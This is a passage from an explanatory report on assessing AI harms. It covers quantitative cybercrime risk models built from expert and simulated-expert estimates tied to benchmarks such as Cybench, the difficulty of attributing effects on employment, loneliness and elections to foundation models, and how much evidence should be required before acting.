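Suppose there are 50 groups that make 4 attempts each, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3, and each success costs $10 million. These numbers are invented. Of the 200 attempts, 1.5% succeed, so the expected loss is three attacks, or $30 million a year. A new AI model could then change the total in several ways:

| What the AI model changes | Successful attacks a year | Expected loss | Marginal risk |
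|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | $30 million | None |
| Malware success (p2) rises from 0.25 to 0.35 | 4.2 | $42 million | $12 million |
| The same, and attempts double and phishing success (p1) rises from 0.2 to 0.3 | 12.6 | $126 million | $96 million |

The increases multiply (1.4 × 2 × 1.5 = 4.2), so three moderate changes together quadruple the total loss. If the last row is correct, an assessor who studied only malware would find an eighth of the added loss. A model that wrote better phishing emails and saved the criminals time would triple the loss even if it were no good at malware.

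### What five experts thought of one step

The 2025 pilot study estimated only p2, the probability for the malware step. Murray and colleagues wanted to connect it to scores on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security puzzles that require breaking into a deliberately flawed program or decoding hidden information. Cybench also records the fastest human team's time on each puzzle, so the researchers could rank the puzzles by difficulty.

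They chose five puzzles, which had taken people between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each one, they asked cybersecurity experts to suppose that it was the hardest puzzle an AI model could solve, and that criminals had full access to that model. The experts then estimated how likely the criminals would be to succeed with their malware. They started from a 25% probability of success without AI, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study.

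The workshop followed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert first gave an estimate alone, with a short reason. The experts then saw one another's answers, discussed them in small groups and gave a second, final estimate, and the researchers combined the results mathematically. The discussion is meant to share evidence and to find out whether people have understood the question in the same way, not to produce agreement. One expert's estimate for the easiest puzzle fell from 75% to 30% after the discussion.

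Seven experts completed the exercise, but the researchers excluded two who turned out to have misinterpreted the question. These are the final estimates of the other five, who were in two separate groups:

| Time the hardest solvable puzzle took people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 45%, 35%, 45% | 27%, 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40%, 32%, 45% | 30%, 30% |
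| 4 hours 4 minutes | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% |

Murray and colleagues concluded that the models of early 2025 raised the probability from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The five answers for the last puzzle average 58%, but no expert's estimate was between 38% and 70%.

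The two groups disagreed about what the puzzles show. Group A thought many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that could solve the hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought each puzzle is an isolated problem, while real malware involves many connected ones, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. In the invented example, Group B's 38% would add about $16 million a year to the expected loss, and Group A's average would add $56 million.

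The close agreement within each group is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experts in a group had heard the same arguments. One expert in Group A moved from 40% to 55% on the fourth puzzle after talking to colleagues who had said 55% and 60%, and might have moved the other way in Group B. The experts had only 15 minutes for each puzzle. They saw the puzzles in order of difficulty, and some said this made them feel they should raise their estimate each time.

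### After a perfect score

In 2024, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench puzzles. Anthropic (2026) published its system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Section 3*, an online summary of the card's cybersecurity results, reports that the model solved all 35 puzzles Anthropic ran, each on the first attempt. According to AI World, Anthropic had already described Cybench as "no longer useful for tracking capability progression" when it released an earlier model, Opus 4.6.

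If the pilot's experts were right, criminals with full access to such a model should now succeed at the malware step 40% to 65% of the time. Full access is a big assumption, since Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders. But open models are only months behind the best closed ones on cybersecurity, so criminals may soon have a model with similar scores, if they don't already.

Nobody appears to have checked the pilot's estimates against real attacks. To do so, a researcher would need to know how many groups got into a company's systems and then failed with their malware. Criminals don't publish their failures, and companies can report only the attacks they notice.

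The mapping also can't distinguish between models that solve every task. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that people underestimated the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 partly because scores on many of the benchmarks they used were close to the maximum. Mythos Preview was in fact much better at developing exploits. Anthropic now reports results on other tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, but experts would have to make new estimates of what scores on those tests mean for crime.

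### From one step to nine scenarios

In December 2025, SaferAI published a fuller method that estimates every factor. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps:

1. *Choose the scenarios.* Assessors combine types of attacker, target and attack, which gave 560 combinations for cybercrime, and keep a few that are realistic and representative.
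2. *Break each scenario into factors.* These are the same kinds of factor as in the pilot, but with more stages between the first intrusion and the damage.
3. *Estimate the risk without AI.* This baseline comes from past incidents and crime data, and a specialist reviews it.
4. *Choose the tests.* Each factor gets the benchmark that seems most relevant to it.
5. *Estimate the effect of AI.* Experts say how each factor would change if a model could solve puzzles up to a given difficulty.
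6. *Combine the estimates.* A computer simulation turns them into a range for the total loss.

For the fifth step, experts give four numbers instead of one: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the truth lies between them. A Monte Carlo simulation then picks an expert at random, draws one value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the experts are about the total. Each draw uses only one expert's values so that a pessimist's high estimates are multiplied together, rather than offset by other experts' lower ones.

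The team also tested one of its reviewers by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in a baseline before sending it to him. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it shows only that one specialist noticed some wrong numbers. The other nine probabilities could still be inaccurate in ways that no specialist would notice.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage. In seven of them, the best AI models of the time increased the expected loss. The main cause of the increase varied by scenario. In some, AI mostly brought in more attackers, and in others it made each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging.

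In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated loss was lower with AI than without it. One explanation given was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, but part of the fall probably came from the method. Suppose that without AI an attack usually costs $1 million but has a one-in-ten chance of costing $20 million, for an average of $2.9 million. An estimator who says that with AI it will cost "about $1.5 million" has raised the usual cost but cut the average almost in half, because the estimate leaves out the rare $20 million attack. Murray and colleagues found that their estimators often gave narrower ranges than the baseline in this way.

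### Replacing the experts with language models

Most of those estimators were simulated by a language model. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Those nine covered a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which could require up to 50 estimates from each of them. For the other eight, the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different kinds of security specialist, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

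On the scenario both covered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower. These differences also multiply, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be far too low, unless the human experts' estimates were far too high. The human experts also disagreed with one another much more about quantities than about probabilities, so the pilot, which asked only about a probability, seems to have been the easy case.

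Lorenz and Fritz (2026) repeated both of SaferAI's exercises with different language models in *Scalable Delphi*. On the pilot's malware question, a panel of GPT-5.1 simulated experts differed from Group A by an average of 5 percentage points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. This doesn't mean that Group A was right, because SaferAI's own simulated experts had matched the more cautious people. A simulated panel can apparently match either group, depending on the model and the instructions.

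The same study gives better evidence that language models can use information sensibly. Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI system's score on a security benchmark and asked the panels to estimate it from the other systems' scores. The two leading models they tested were off by only about 4 to 6 points on average. But a benchmark score is much easier to predict than a crime rate, and the panels could see how similar systems had done.

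Repeating questions to simulated experts was much easier than reconvening nine busy specialists, and it also helped to expose a badly worded question. SaferAI's ransomware scenario stated that 30% of victims pay a ransom of $550,000. Most of the simulated experts multiplied these figures and started from $165,000, but the question was about the amount a paying victim hands over. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded it, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median.

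### Harms with no record or no clear steps

Experts on cybercrime can consult decades of incident data, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that experts on biological weapons have to reason about attacks that have not occurred. The paper recommends panels that include specialists in weapons and in defence against them, because someone who can interpret a biology benchmark may not know what a real attacker would find difficult.

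SaferAI doesn't claim that its method works for bias or labour market disruption, where the harm builds up gradually. With the homework tutor, there is no single event to assign a probability to. A pupil gets a slightly worse explanation, loses some confidence and asks fewer questions, and each of these changes affects the others.

Researchers can still ask experts about such harms as a whole. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries, who estimated how severe the harm would be over five years from each of 24 kinds of risk, including discrimination and socioeconomic harms. The survey covers much more than a model of ransomware does. But if two experts give different estimates for a category, the estimates don't show whether the experts disagree about how many people will be affected, how badly, or what would have happened without AI.

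### False precision

The product of six guesses is still a guess, even if a figure like $126 million can make it look like a measurement. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, some of whom doubted that detailed models are worth building with such poor data. Adding detail can create "a false sense of accuracy", because each new factor adds another number that somebody has to guess.

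The size of the combined error depends on whether the individual errors are related. If each of the six factors in the invented example is typically wrong by a factor of two and the errors are unrelated, some will cancel out and the total will typically be wrong by a factor of about five. If the experts overestimate AI by a factor of two at every step, the total will be 64 times too high. Related errors seem likely, since an expert who is impressed by a model's malware will probably be impressed by its phishing emails too.

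The factors are also related to each other. A model that is good at writing malware is likely to be good at hiding it, and more criminals will attempt an attack if it usually works. SaferAI's method partly accounts for this, because experts estimate each probability assuming that the previous step succeeded, but it doesn't connect the number of attackers to their chance of success. Jackson and colleagues explain that modellers tend to leave such links out because each one needs its own estimate, and the number of possible links rises from 10 with five factors to 45 with ten.

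SaferAI replies that the alternative to an uncertain number is usually a vague word. Under the EU's Code of Practice, for example, a company may describe a risk as "moderate", and nobody can later show that it was wrong. But if a risk model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and the damage doesn't change, somebody has to explain why. People can also see where they disagree more easily when they use numbers. Using only words, Groups A and B might both have said that a model "could help criminals", and nobody would have noticed that they meant very different things.

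This is a good argument for writing the numbers down, but a much weaker one for acting on the total. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The argument also doesn't justify publishing 58%, because the experts' answers fell into two clusters, at about 38% and 72%, and a reader learns more from those clusters and the reasons for them.

Some decisions don't require an estimate of total harm. If better email filters halve the chance that phishing succeeds, they halve the expected loss, whether it is $30 million or $300 million. A company can therefore compare two defences using a model that is wrong about the amount of damage, provided the model is roughly right about how the steps leading to harm combine. Deciding whether a risk is below a limit does require an estimate of the total. American aviation rules, for instance, require catastrophic failures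 to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Current company thresholds mostly avoid the need for such an estimate because they are levels of capability, not of expected loss.

### What would validate a risk model

An insurer can check a model of flood risk against records of past floods. Jackson and colleagues find that no comparable records exist for checking AI risk models, even in cybersecurity, where the data are best. Models of catastrophic risk are even harder to check, because they are meant to prevent the events that would test them.

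Modellers can run some checks without data on outcomes. They can vary each number within its plausible range to see which ones change the answer, since errors in the others matter less. They can also build several models with different structures and compare their results. These checks can show that a model is fragile, but a model could pass them all and still be wrong, because every version might rest on the same mistaken belief about criminals.

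A better test is to publish a prediction of an uplift trial's result before the trial, which SaferAI hopes to do. A trial could easily distinguish between the predictions of the pilot's two groups. If 25% of people succeed at a suitable task without AI, a trial with about 20 people in each arm would have at least an 80% chance of detecting the rise to 72% that Group A expected. Detecting a rise to only 38% would take about 200 in each arm. The participants would have to match real criminal groups in skill, which is difficult to arrange, and the trial would test only one of the six numbers.

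Estimating the other factors requires data from actual crime, and security companies and large firms such as Google and Microsoft may have enough of it. Murray and colleagues say that one of their ransomware models predicts an increase large enough for such companies to detect. It predicts that once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, a benchmark based on real software flaws, each criminal group will carry out substantially more "double extortion" attacks, in which criminals both lock a victim's files and threaten to publish them.

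One year's figures would not be enough to test the prediction. If all six numbers in the invented example were exactly right, there would be three successful attacks a year on average, but about one year in twenty would still have none. And even if attacks did increase as predicted, AI might not be the cause, because criminals' methods, companies' defences and the models would all have changed in the meantime.

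## Tracing changes in society to foundation models

*Attribution* means showing how much of an observed change a given factor caused. Suppose average exam results in a school district fall by two points in the year after it buys the homework tutor. The tutor may have caused all of the fall or none of it, or it may have prevented a larger one. To find out, a researcher has to estimate what the results would have been without the tutor, which nobody can observe.

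### Why attribution is difficult

Researchers rarely have a comparison group that foundation models haven't affected. Most countries got ChatGPT on the same day in November 2022, and a new model can affect people who never use it. For example, a translator who avoids chatbots can still lose customers to one who uses them. If both translators' incomes fall equally because clients now expect lower prices, comparing the two will show no harm.

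Other things changed around the same time. American interest rates started to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and employers were still adjusting to the end of the pandemic.

Slow adoption of AI makes its effects harder to detect in overall figures. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, cites Census Bureau figures showing that 25% of US business establishments use AI. If AI cut employment by 4% in those establishments and had no effect elsewhere, overall employment would fall by about 1% (assuming that users and non-users are similar in size), which would be easy to mistake for an ordinary slowdown.

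People and institutions also adapt. Teachers who suspect a chatbot is writing their pupils' essays may have pupils write them in class instead. A researcher who then finds little cheating has measured the combined effect of the chatbot and the teachers' response, and has missed the hours teachers spent making the change.

Finally, a product may use several models. The tutoring company could send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to another developer's model, then replace both over the summer. Even if the district proved that the tutor lowered grades, it wouldn't know which model caused the drop. Most studies avoid this problem by attributing changes to "chatbots" or "AI" in general. That may be enough for a government planning to retrain workers, but not for one deciding whether a particular model should stay on the market.

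### Small effects on very many people

A chatbot that harms 0.1% of a billion users harms a million people, but researchers could easily fail to notice. Suppose that 5.0% of people would become depressed in a given year anyway, and that using the chatbot raises this to 5.1%. For a study with two groups of equal size, one with the chatbot and one without, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

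people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of depression, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. With rates of 0.050 and 0.051, the required sample is about 750,000 people per group, or 1.5 million in total. The Active Site laboratory trial, which was large for its field, had 153 participants.

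The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the rates, so a diluted effect is much harder to detect. If a researcher can only compare a region where 60% of people use the chatbot with one where 40% do, the expected difference shrinks from 0.1 percentage points to 0.02. The study would then need almost 19 million people in each region.

Harms that are otherwise rare are much easier to detect. A rise from 1 in 1,000 people to 2 in 1,000 is also a rise of 0.1 percentage points, but detecting it takes only about 23,500 people per group. Doctors connected the drug thalidomide to birth defects partly because the defects were so unusual. Loneliness, unemployment and poor grades are common and have many causes, so a small increase is hard to notice.

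A huge sample reduces only the error due to chance. If the people who use the chatbot are slightly younger or poorer than those who don't, that alone could easily produce a difference of 0.1 points. A study of ten million people would measure that difference precisely, but the chatbot would not have caused it.

### Young workers in the United States

The best-known evidence that AI is reducing employment comes from the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. An occupation is "exposed" if language models could help with many of its tasks, whether or not anyone in it uses the models.

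The August 2026 update, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), uses a simpler measure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). By the same measure, the shortfall in July 2025 was 15%.

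Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of economy-wide job losses. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% in the whole sample. The gap among young workers comes from employers hiring fewer of them, since young workers became less likely to leave exposed jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked several rival explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth:

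| Rival explanation | Check | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | No adjustment | 17.9 points |
| Higher interest rates | Adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to them | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | Adjust for how common it is in each occupation | 15.2 points |
| Changes affecting graduates | Adjust for the share of workers with degrees | 9.1 points |
| All three | Adjust for them together | 8.0 points, not statistically significant |

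Leaving out computer occupations or technology firms also made little difference, so a slump in technology hiring doesn't explain the gap. Education is the more serious alternative explanation, because adjusting for it halves the estimate. The pandemic may have left new graduates less well prepared, which would reduce hiring in graduate jobs with or without AI. But language models are also especially good at the written knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as the ends of a range.

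The timing is also ambiguous. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations rose 13 points relative to other occupations by mid-2020, early in the pandemic, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the earlier gain. If that were the whole explanation, the decline should have stopped in late 2022, when the old balance returned, but it continued for more than three years afterward. This is good evidence of a lasting change, though AI need not be its only cause.

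The strongest evidence that AI caused the losses is where they occurred. They were concentrated in occupations where people mostly have Anthropic's Claude do tasks for them, not in those where people mostly work on tasks with it. The link between this kind of use and the losses was strongest for the youngest workers and weakened with age. Neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce this pattern.

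The national size of the effect is much less certain. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The 95% interval for the survey estimate runs from a 5.5-point loss to a 1.1-point gain. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive facts, not estimates of what AI caused.

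### Danish workers who used chatbots

Unlike the American study, the Danish evidence includes information about who used chatbots. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official employment records. The same researchers updated the work in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026).

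They used *difference-in-differences*, which compares how much two groups changed rather than where they ended up. Suppose chatbot users' average monthly pay rose from 40,000 to 42,000 kroner and non-users' pay rose from 37,000 to 39,000. Users earned 3,000 kroner more both before and after chatbots. Both groups gained 2,000 kroner, so the estimated effect of chatbots is zero. The method removes fixed differences between the groups and any change that affected both equally. It depends on the assumption that without chatbots the two groups' pay would have changed by the same amount.

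Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates of chatbots' effects on earnings and working hours were all close to zero. They could rule out average effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release, and they found no effect even among people who used chatbots daily or said that chatbots made them much more productive.

Most of this is compatible with the American results, which also show little change in pay and no increase in departures. The two studies conflict over young workers. Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. If chatbots were doing junior employees' work, the losses should have been largest where people used chatbots most.

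This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the decline, but it isn't conclusive. It compares workplaces where chatbot use was higher with workplaces where it was lower, rather than absent. Even in workplaces with no encouragement, tools or training, about 40% of workers had used a chatbot at work and 7% did so daily. In workplaces with all three, the figures were 93% and 28%. Employers might also stop hiring juniors before adopting AI because they expect it to do juniors' work soon. The Danish records also stop in December 2024, when models were much less capable and the American gap was smaller.

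AI probably explains some of the American decline, but nobody has shown how much. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, similarly concludes that AI's effect on total employment is probably small and that AI may be part of the reason new graduates are struggling.

Data on companies' spending show that some employers substitute AI for people. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) found that the most exposed firms replaced each dollar of labour with about three cents of spending on AI. But a firm that saves money this way may expand and hire people for other work, so the paper doesn't conclude that AI will replace labour across the economy.

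The Danish study found a possible benefit, with the same kind of uncertainty. Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to move into a new occupation, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. The chatbot may have helped them learn the new job, or ambition may have led them to try both the chatbot and the job.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

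Counts of layoffs take the cause from employers instead of estimating it statistically. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, keeps a similar count for the United States. It recorded 112,713 such cuts from January to July 2026, about 24% of all announced cuts. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that this count records the reasons employers give and does not independently measure the cause.

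Employers have reasons to favor some explanations for layoffs over others. Blaming AI rather than falling sales can make a chief executive look modern to investors instead of unsuccessful. On an official form, employers may instead avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that file notices of mass layoffs to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed. The National Law Review reports that more than 160 companies filed notices in about a year, and none attributed the layoffs to AI or automation. The notices don't show whether AI played no part or some companies chose not to report it.

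The monthly figures also change too quickly to reflect what models can do. According to Lichtenberg, employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 job cuts in May 2026, but for only 1,265 in October. AI's ability to replace people did not fall by 97% in those five months. A few large announcements can dominate one month's total, and companies may have found other explanations more convenient by autumn.

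A layoff count also misses jobs that employers never advertise. If the American payroll study is right, reduced hiring is the main way AI affects young workers, so the count could fall to zero while the damage continued.

Even an honest employer might struggle to answer the question. Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm has said that the money for these roles is going to AI, whether or not AI is replacing the roles. If a company dismisses 500 people to pay for a data centre, AI is a cause of the layoffs, but no model does those people's work. The same spending creates jobs elsewhere. Goldman estimates that employment in construction connected to data centres is 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022. Subtracting these jobs from the layoff figure would be a mistake, because the layoff figure is a count of announcements, the jobs figure is an estimate from a trend, and the construction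 work ends when the buildings are finished.

### Loneliness and AI companions

The evidence on companionship has a different problem, because loneliness could easily be the cause of AI use rather than its effect. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, according to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (404 Media, November 2026).

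Chatbots may make people lonely by taking up time they would have spent with friends, but lonely people may be more likely to try a chatbot. Suppose that 20% of young people are lonely, and that 55% of lonely people use an AI companion, compared with 27.5% of the rest. Overall, 33% would use one, as in the survey. Even if the companions had no effect on loneliness, one in three users would be lonely, compared with about one in seven non-users. The gap could remain even if companions made people slightly less lonely.

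A single survey can't separate these explanations, because it records loneliness and chatbot use at the same time. About 93% of the young people had at least one strong friendship in person, so AI probably hasn't replaced friends altogether for most of them. That figure doesn't show whether those friendships have become weaker.

A randomised trial can show which way causation runs, but only for the factors the researchers randomise. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed 981 adults for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a way of using ChatGPT (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or on any subject).

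People who talked about personal matters ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but they tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The researchers assigned the topics at random, so this is evidence that the topics caused the differences. The chatbot's voices at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but this advantage shrank among people who used the chatbot a lot.

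In a result similar to Gallup's, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it, and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how long to use it, and the lonelier ones may have talked longer, so this result has the same weakness as the survey. Every participant also used a chatbot, so the trial couldn't test whether having one is better or worse than having none. A trial could test that by asking a randomly chosen group of existing users to stop for a few months, though the heaviest users would probably be the least willing to take part.

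The trial shows that a chatbot's design and the way people use it can change how they feel, at least over four weeks. Neither study supports the claim that AI companions are making a generation lonely, or the claim that they are harmless.

### Persuasion and elections

Researchers have good evidence that chatbots can change people's minds, but very little evidence about whether they have changed an election result. Bengio and colleagues conclude that, in experiments, AI-generated content can be as persuasive as human-written content.

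Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues had Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the two main candidates (*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, 2025). The chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shifts were about 10 points.

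In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

Participants in these experiments had agreed to a conversation about politics, and most were paid for it. In a real campaign, few people will argue with the other side's chatbot. Suppose 1% of voters have such a conversation and it changes the votes of 4% of them. Then 4 voters in every 10,000 switch. No opinion poll could detect that change, but it would be enough to decide an extremely close election.

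AI's observed effects on elections in 2024 were much less dramatic than many had predicted. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that half of the cases involved no attempt to deceive. In the other cases, the creators could have made similar content cheaply without AI, so the marginal risk was low. *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (Alan Turing Institute, 2024) found no evidence that AI-made disinformation had measurably changed the US election result, but attributed this mainly to a lack of data on how voters had responded. This is weak evidence of safety, since a small effect would not have shown up in the available data.

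A count of deepfakes also leaves out voters who ask a chatbot for information. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau et al., 2025) found that as many as 13% of British voters had done so in the week before the 2024 election. In the accompanying trials, talking to a chatbot improved people's political knowledge about as much as searching the web. The benefit of using a chatbot therefore depends on whether it replaces a web search or no research at all.

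It is too early to know much about the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, because states take months to finish updating their records of who voted. The ballot is secret, so even complete records won't show whom people voted for. Researchers can use the records to link chatbot use to turnout, but to study the choice of candidate they have to rely on what voters tell them or on results for whole areas.

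### Why the same model does different damage

A finding from one country may not hold in another, because the harm also depends on the society. Suppose that criminals use the same model to send a million scam emails to each of two countries, and that every victim pays £2,000:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| People who pay | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 400 |
| Money taken | £2 million | £5 million |
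| Share that banks recover | 80% | 10% |
| Final loss | £400,000 | £4.5 million |

The model is the same in both countries, but Country B loses about eleven times as much. Its loss also can't be divided neatly between the model and the banks. Without the emails, Country B would have avoided the whole £4.5 million loss. If its banks recovered money as well as Country A's do, it would have avoided £3.5 million. These shares add up to much more than 100% because the loss depends on both causes, so a claim that AI is responsible for "60% of the harm" may have no clear meaning.

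Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a way to describe such differences. They sort a country's characteristics into three categories:

- *Vulnerability* covers background conditions that make harm more likely or worse, such as heavy reliance on online services or a weak health system.
- *Coping capacity* covers what a country can use immediately after something goes wrong, such as emergency services, stocks of medicine and teams that respond to cyberattacks.
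- *Adaptive capacity* covers longer-term measures, such as security standards, training and checks on orders of synthetic DNA.

An assessor picks measurable indicators for each category. Gandhi and colleagues tried this for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks in Australia. They found that 30.5% of businesses with ten or more employees had experienced cyber incidents, compared with an OECD average of about 20%. Australia is in the top group of an international cybersecurity index, but only 15% of its government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. For biological attacks, Australia scored 100% on real-time disease surveillance but did not require synthetic DNA to be screened before sale.

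A developer could use results like these to decide where a model needs stronger safeguards, and a government could use them to find weaknesses that are worth fixing anyway. But the framework doesn't estimate harm. Gandhi and colleagues didn't calculate an overall score, and they acknowledge that they couldn't say whether Australia's resilience was adequate without a target or figures for other countries.

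Some of the indicators are also distant proxies. The number of developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, stands in for the number of cybersecurity professionals. Claude made one of the assessments, grading Australia's health response plan B− against a NATO standard. Nobody has yet tested whether countries that do well on these indicators suffer less harm from AI. To do so, researchers would have to solve the attribution problem in many countries at once.

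### Study designs that would improve attribution

*Staggered access* is often the most practical improvement. Suppose the school district has 40 schools and gives the homework tutor to 20 of them this year, chosen at random, and to the other 20 next year. The results might look like this:

| | Average score before | Average score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools with the tutor | 70 | 71 | +1 |
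| Schools still waiting | 69 | 72 | +3 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is that the tutor lowered scores by two points. A simple before-and-after comparison would count the tutor as a success, because scores rose at the schools that had it. The district chose the schools by lottery, so keener schools couldn't choose to get the tutor first. With only 40 schools, the estimate would still be uncertain, however many pupils they had, because a new head teacher or a flu outbreak affects a whole school.

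Companies already introduce products in stages, so this needn't cost much. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) used a company's gradual introduction of an AI assistant to study 5,172 customer-support agents. Access raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average. The company didn't use a lottery to decide which agents got access first, so there is more room for doubt than in the school example.

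Governments sometimes create a comparison by accident, as when Italy's data protection authority made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks in 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. More Italians also started using tools that get around blocks, so people had adapted before any slower effect could appear.

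Linking usage to outcomes, as researchers did in Denmark, would help most in studying effects on jobs and health. National registers cover millions of people, enough for 750,000 per group on some questions, and they don't rely on people's own accounts of how they are doing. Researchers still need reliable information about who used what. The Danish researchers used a survey because companies hold the usage logs and rarely share them. Partnership on AI rates even the leading providers' progress on sharing and enabling research into societal impacts as only "moderate". With users' consent, a statistics agency could match the logs to its registers and let researchers see only the combined results.

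Companies can also run experiments that outsiders can't. A chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users could randomly select some of them to receive a reminder to take a break, and detect a change of 0.1 percentage points in the share who say they are lonely. It could randomly assign each user to one of two models to see whether one of them was causing a problem. Both experiments need users' consent and outside oversight, since the company would be testing whether its own product makes people unhappy.

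None of these designs works well when a model affects everyone at once. If every pupil in a country has an AI tutor, universities may respond to the better applications by raising their entry requirements. Pupils who got the tutor a year early would face the same requirements as everyone else, so comparing the two groups wouldn't reveal the increase.

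## How much evidence is needed before acting

Studies that can trace a change in society to a model take years, while the best models improve from month to month. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench rules that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. Bengio and colleagues say the dilemma arises mainly because researchers can't yet predict reliably how a new model will behave and developers keep much of what they know private. Competition between companies and the slow pace of legislation make it worse.

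### Believing a claim and acting on it

A standard of proof is the strength of evidence someone requires before taking a given action. People can easily confuse it with the standard for believing a claim. In the trial of an AI tutor by Liu and colleagues, the estimated drop in grades across all courses was statistically significant only at the looser 10% level. A journal editor could reasonably refuse to print that the tutor lowers grades, while a university could just as reasonably switch it off for a term, because the university would lose little by doing so and the grades matter to its students.

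Evidence can also be strong enough to establish a harm without justifying a system's withdrawal. A school district may be certain that its homework tutor gives worse answers in one dialect and still keep it, if pupils who speak that dialect and pupils who don't both learn more with it than without it.

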